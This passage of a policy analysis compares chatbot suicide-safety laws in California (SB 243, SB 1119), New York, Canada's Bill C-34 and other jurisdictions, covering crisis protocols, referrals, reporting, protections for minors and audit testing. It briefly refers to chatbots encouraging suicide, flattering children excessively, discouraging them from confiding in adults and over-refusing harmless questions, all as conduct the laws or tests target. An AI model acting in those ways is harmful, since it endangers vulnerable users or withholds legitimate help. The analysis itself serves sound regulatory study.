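| California's SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots, mainly those that admit under-18s | 1 July 2027 for the main duties | Public prosecutors and harmed children can sue |
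| Canada's Bill C-34 | Chatbots with many users, and smaller ones that the government designates as risky | Not yet law | Penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue; fines of up to C$20 million or 5% for the worst offences |

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. By 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper expects that some provisions could take years to come into force, because regulations must still settle most of the details (*An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, 2026).

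### Which chatbots count as companions

California's 2025 law SB 243, *Companion chatbots*, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, so ChatGPT probably qualifies even though OpenAI presents it as a general assistant. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, and some people confide in it for months.

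SB 243 exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The word "only" makes it hard for a general assistant to qualify, since the same person may ask it for help with a spreadsheet and then tell it about a divorce. No court seems to have ruled on whether general assistants qualify. SB 867, another California law from September 2026, amends the section that contains the definition, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), so developers also need to check the new wording.

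Before the governor signed SB 243, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill might cover a hotel's virtual concierge if guests liked the concierge enough to keep chatting. The customer service exemption should protect a concierge that only handles bookings and room service, but is less likely to protect one designed to befriend guests.

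SB 243 places its duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available to users in California. A company that builds a companion app on another developer's model through an API is therefore an operator. The model's developer is an operator of its own app, but selling API access doesn't obviously make it responsible for its customer's app. The law thus relies on the app maker to add safeguards, although the model may behave much less safely through an API than in its developer's own app.

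A child might tell a video game character about suicidal thoughts. SB 243 exempts such a character only if it is limited to talking about the game and cannot discuss mental health or self-harm. A character connected to a general language model would probably not qualify unless the game's developer had restricted it. Even without the exemption, SB 243 would not apply to a character that couldn't sustain a relationship from one interaction to the next.

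New York's definition covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship", according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*. OpenAI could argue more plausibly in New York than in California that it designed ChatGPT for something else. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) is closer to California's law. It covers any publicly accessible chatbot that people could use to simulate a lasting relationship, including one that resembles therapy. But the government has yet to decide how many users a chatbot needs before the duties apply, so a small companion app might have duties in California and none in Canada.

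### Keeping a protocol and preventing harmful output

Under SB 243, an operator can't let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The law doesn't define that phrase. A sensible reading would cover method information and encouragement, but a literal one could also cover national suicide statistics or a novelist's chapter about a bereaved brother. A cautious company might refuse to provide either.

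New York's law focuses on what the user says. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If a chatbot detected such a statement, showed a helpline number and then gave information about methods, its operator might argue that it had followed the protocol, though a prosecutor could reply that it had not addressed the danger.

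Bill C-34 does not clearly cover chatbots that give neutral information about suicide methods. It would require operators to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages suicide, and the risk that it gives users content that advocates or counsels suicide and could lead a child to die. If a user asks about a method without saying anything about himself, a neutral, accurate answer would not clearly encourage, advocate or counsel suicide. The bill's crisis duty would not clearly apply either, because the user has not disclosed suicidal thoughts. Later regulations could add method information to the list of harmful behaviour, but Parliament could settle the question now with a short amendment.

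### The right to sue under SB 243

Anyone harmed by an operator's violation of SB 243 can ask a court to order the operator to comply. They can also recover legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. New York's law gives users no such right, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* points out. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

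A claim under SB 243 avoids some of the argument over whether a chatbot's maker owes its users any duty, because the statute creates one. A family that sues still has to show that the violation caused the injury. That might be fairly easy if the operator lacked the required protocol and the chatbot urged someone to die. It would be harder if the only violation was a missing helpline notice, since many people who see a helpline number never call it.

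SB 243 adds to existing duties and doesn't replace them, so an operator that complies with it can still face other claims. For example, showing the required notice is not by itself a defense to a negligence suit.

### Referring users to crisis services

When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, California and New York both require the chatbot's operator to provide a notification that refers the user to a crisis service. A banner with a hotline number satisfies this requirement. Neither state requires the operator to check whether the number works, whether the user called it, or what the chatbot said next.

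Canada's bill is stricter. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct them to a suitable service where they can talk to a person at that moment. The operator could probably still comply by displaying the number of a staffed crisis line, without a warm handoff.

The same duty applies to users who say they intend to seriously harm someone else. DLA Piper thinks it is almost certainly a response to the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. An abrupt interruption may be suitable for someone asking for help with an attack, but it is much less suitable for a woman who has just told a chatbot that she wishes she were dead. If most flags are false alarms, interruptions would also affect many people who are not suicidal.

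The bill doesn't specify whether the conversation can resume. A developer could read "interrupt" as a pause in which the chatbot offers to connect the user with help, then keeps talking with them while they decide. A developer worried about fines might end the chat, which Saltz and Leibowicz warn could amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. The committee could prevent this by stating that a chatbot may continue to offer support after the referral.

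### Publishing and reporting

SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their protocols. From July 2027, they must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The reports must describe the protocols and give the number of crisis notifications the operator issued in the previous calendar year, without identifying users.

The number of notifications each company reports could be almost useless for comparing companies. For example, two chatbots might each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. The first shows one notification each to 9,000 of them and to 60,000 people who are not at risk. The second shows 23 notifications each to only 3,000 of the people at risk. Both companies would report 69,000 notifications, although the first chatbot missed 1,000 people at risk and the second missed 7,000.

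A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft of SB 243 describes more useful requirements. Operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to submit to regular independent audits. Legislators removed all three requirements before passing the bill. The law still requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't name any.

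Canada's bill would require operators to publish a digital safety plan for each chatbot. Each plan would include the operator's own assessment of how well its measures reduce harmful content and harmful behaviour, and the indicators it used. The bill does not expressly extend that assessment to the crisis-interruption duty. An operator would have to explain how it complies with that duty, but might not have to show that anyone reached a human being.

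The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could order companies to give approved researchers access to some of the data behind these plans. But such orders depend on data inventories that exclude the content of users' conversations. Researchers might learn how many times a safeguard operated but not what the chatbot said. Excluding conversations protects users' privacy, but researchers would not get the transcripts that Laura Reiley wants them to study.

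### Protecting minors

When an operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, replaces these duties with much more detailed ones. California's governor signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's support, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

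SB 1119 may leave operators without the old duties or most of the new ones for six months, unless another provision covers the interval. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the law. SB 1119 deletes the old duties without setting a later date, but most of the new ones start on 1 July 2027.

SB 1119 requires operators either to use age information from the user's device or app store or to apply most of the child protections to everyone, so they can't avoid its duties by not asking about age. Operators that admit children must also have a crisis protocol and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm, discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult, or flattering the child excessively. Several of these rules address behaviour that the Raines allege in their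 lawsuit.

If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law requires it to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law allows either response. An operator should not notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger.

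If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Keeping them would make it less likely that the evidence is gone when families look for it.

By default, children will be able to use an operator's companion chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbots won't retain information from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory restriction exempts information needed to keep the child safe, so OpenAI's safety summaries could probably continue. The time limit has no similar exception, so operators should make sure that a child who discloses suicidal thoughts just before reaching the limit can still get help afterward.

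### Submitting to audit

SB 1119 also requires operators to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. They must summarise their tests for harm to children, describe their methods and reduce the risks they find. Operators that relied only on public tests must justify not doing more. This is an advance on SB 243, because new models can get worse at some of these tasks, as Claude Mythos 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

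Independent auditors will then examine whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The audits are confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them starting in 2028. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company always followed its crisis protocol even if the protocol helped no one.

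The law requires operators to test with samples of children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. They must do this by January 2028 and every two years after that. A similar test of ChatGPT's trusted contacts might have shown how hard the feature was to find.

### Rules elsewhere

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes the bill as consistent with laws in the UK, the European Union and Australia. Those laws address conversations between suicidal people and chatbots less fully.

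The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require a suicide protocol. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban might apply to a companion app that deliberately isolated a lonely teenager, but probably not to a chatbot that answered a question it should have declined. Under the adopted text, most chatbots must also make clear from August 2026 that they are AI.

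Ofcom explained in a 2024 letter to companies that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it searches the web or is part of a service on which users share content with each other. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user could fall outside the Act, even if it produces text that a forum would have to remove. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Fines under the Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

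Australia has industry codes that explicitly cover AI companions. From March 2026, they require providers to keep children away from sexual content and material that promotes suicide or self-harm, by checking users' ages if necessary. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million, though the codes give adults much less protection.

China's internet regulator proposed the most interventionist rules in a December 2025 draft on human-like AI. If a user explicitly said they intended to die by suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The final rules may differ from the draft. A human takeover would connect the user directly to a person, which Western companies have found difficult to do, but it would need a large trained staff, and some users would hide their thoughts to keep the company from contacting their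 family.

### Testing whether the protocol works

Most of the direct responses to the more dangerous questions in RAND's audit also referred the user to help. A regulator that counted referrals would include each of these responses in its total, even though the user would have been safer with no reply.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that concern about chatbots prompted investigations by the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children. The orders were part of a study, so they did not require any chatbot to meet a standard.

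A law could require independent testers to hold realistic conversations with the finished app, including long ones and ones in which the user only hints at suicide. Clinicians would record how often the app gave method information or encouragement, missed a disclosure, or refused a harmless question. Counting refusals would keep a company from passing by having its app decline to discuss suicide. Testers would need to keep some conversations secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them, and to repeat the tests after major updates.

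The main objection to setting a passing score in law is that nobody has agreed on what a good reply is. Saltz and Leibowicz list how to measure safety and effectiveness among the questions the industry hasn't agreed on. A legislature that fixed a score now might lock in a poor test. It could instead require companies to publish their results on a common set of tests, and leave any minimum score until researchers know which results matter. A minimum for withholding method information could come sooner than one for warmth or empathy, because experts agree much more about it.

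Small developers would find this testing expensive. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 conversations, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations with no failures. At five minutes each, these would take a clinician 250 hours. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a company with two employees might not. New York's daily penalty would also be harder on small developers. At $15,000 a day, it comes to about $5.5 million a year, which is enough to close a small app but a minor expense for a very large company.

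Exempting small developers would leave out some of the companion apps that worry clinicians most. A better way to reduce small developers' costs would be to have the company that sells the model test it with a standard set of safety instructions and publish the results. An app maker that used those instructions unchanged would need only a short additional test. SB 1119 already lets an operator complete one risk assessment for several comparable chatbots. Bill C-34 requires the regulator to consider a social media company's size and resources when judging its measures against harmful content, but has no similar requirement for chatbots.

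Steel and colleagues point out that Canada can regulate the consumer app and the developer's system but not the training of a model abroad. Testing the finished product would partly avoid this problem, because a company could fix a failure by changing the model, the instructions or the filters, as long as the app passed.

The privacy objection is stronger against monitoring than against testing. Under Bill C-34, operators need not proactively search for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt a suicidal conversation unless software checks what users write. Critics such as the Justice Centre (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, argue that the bill's duties are vague and would encourage companies to censor too much. The bill's rules on harmful social media content explicitly protect users' expression, but its chatbot duties do not repeat this protection.

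Software can check a message and discard the result without anyone reading it. The greater danger comes from companies keeping records, and from people learning that a company might share them. Canada's regulator would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the police, but these would cover only threats to other people. Users who disclose suicidal thoughts would have less to fear if the law also stated that companies don't have to report those users to the police.

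Tests with invented conversations need no personal data, so only checks on real use intrude on users' privacy. Slingshot AI's audit of Ash suggests a way to limit that intrusion, since psychologists read only the conversations that an AI judge had flagged. A regulator could require outside auditors to do a similar review with names removed, and to read a small random sample of unflagged conversations to see what the AI judge had missed.
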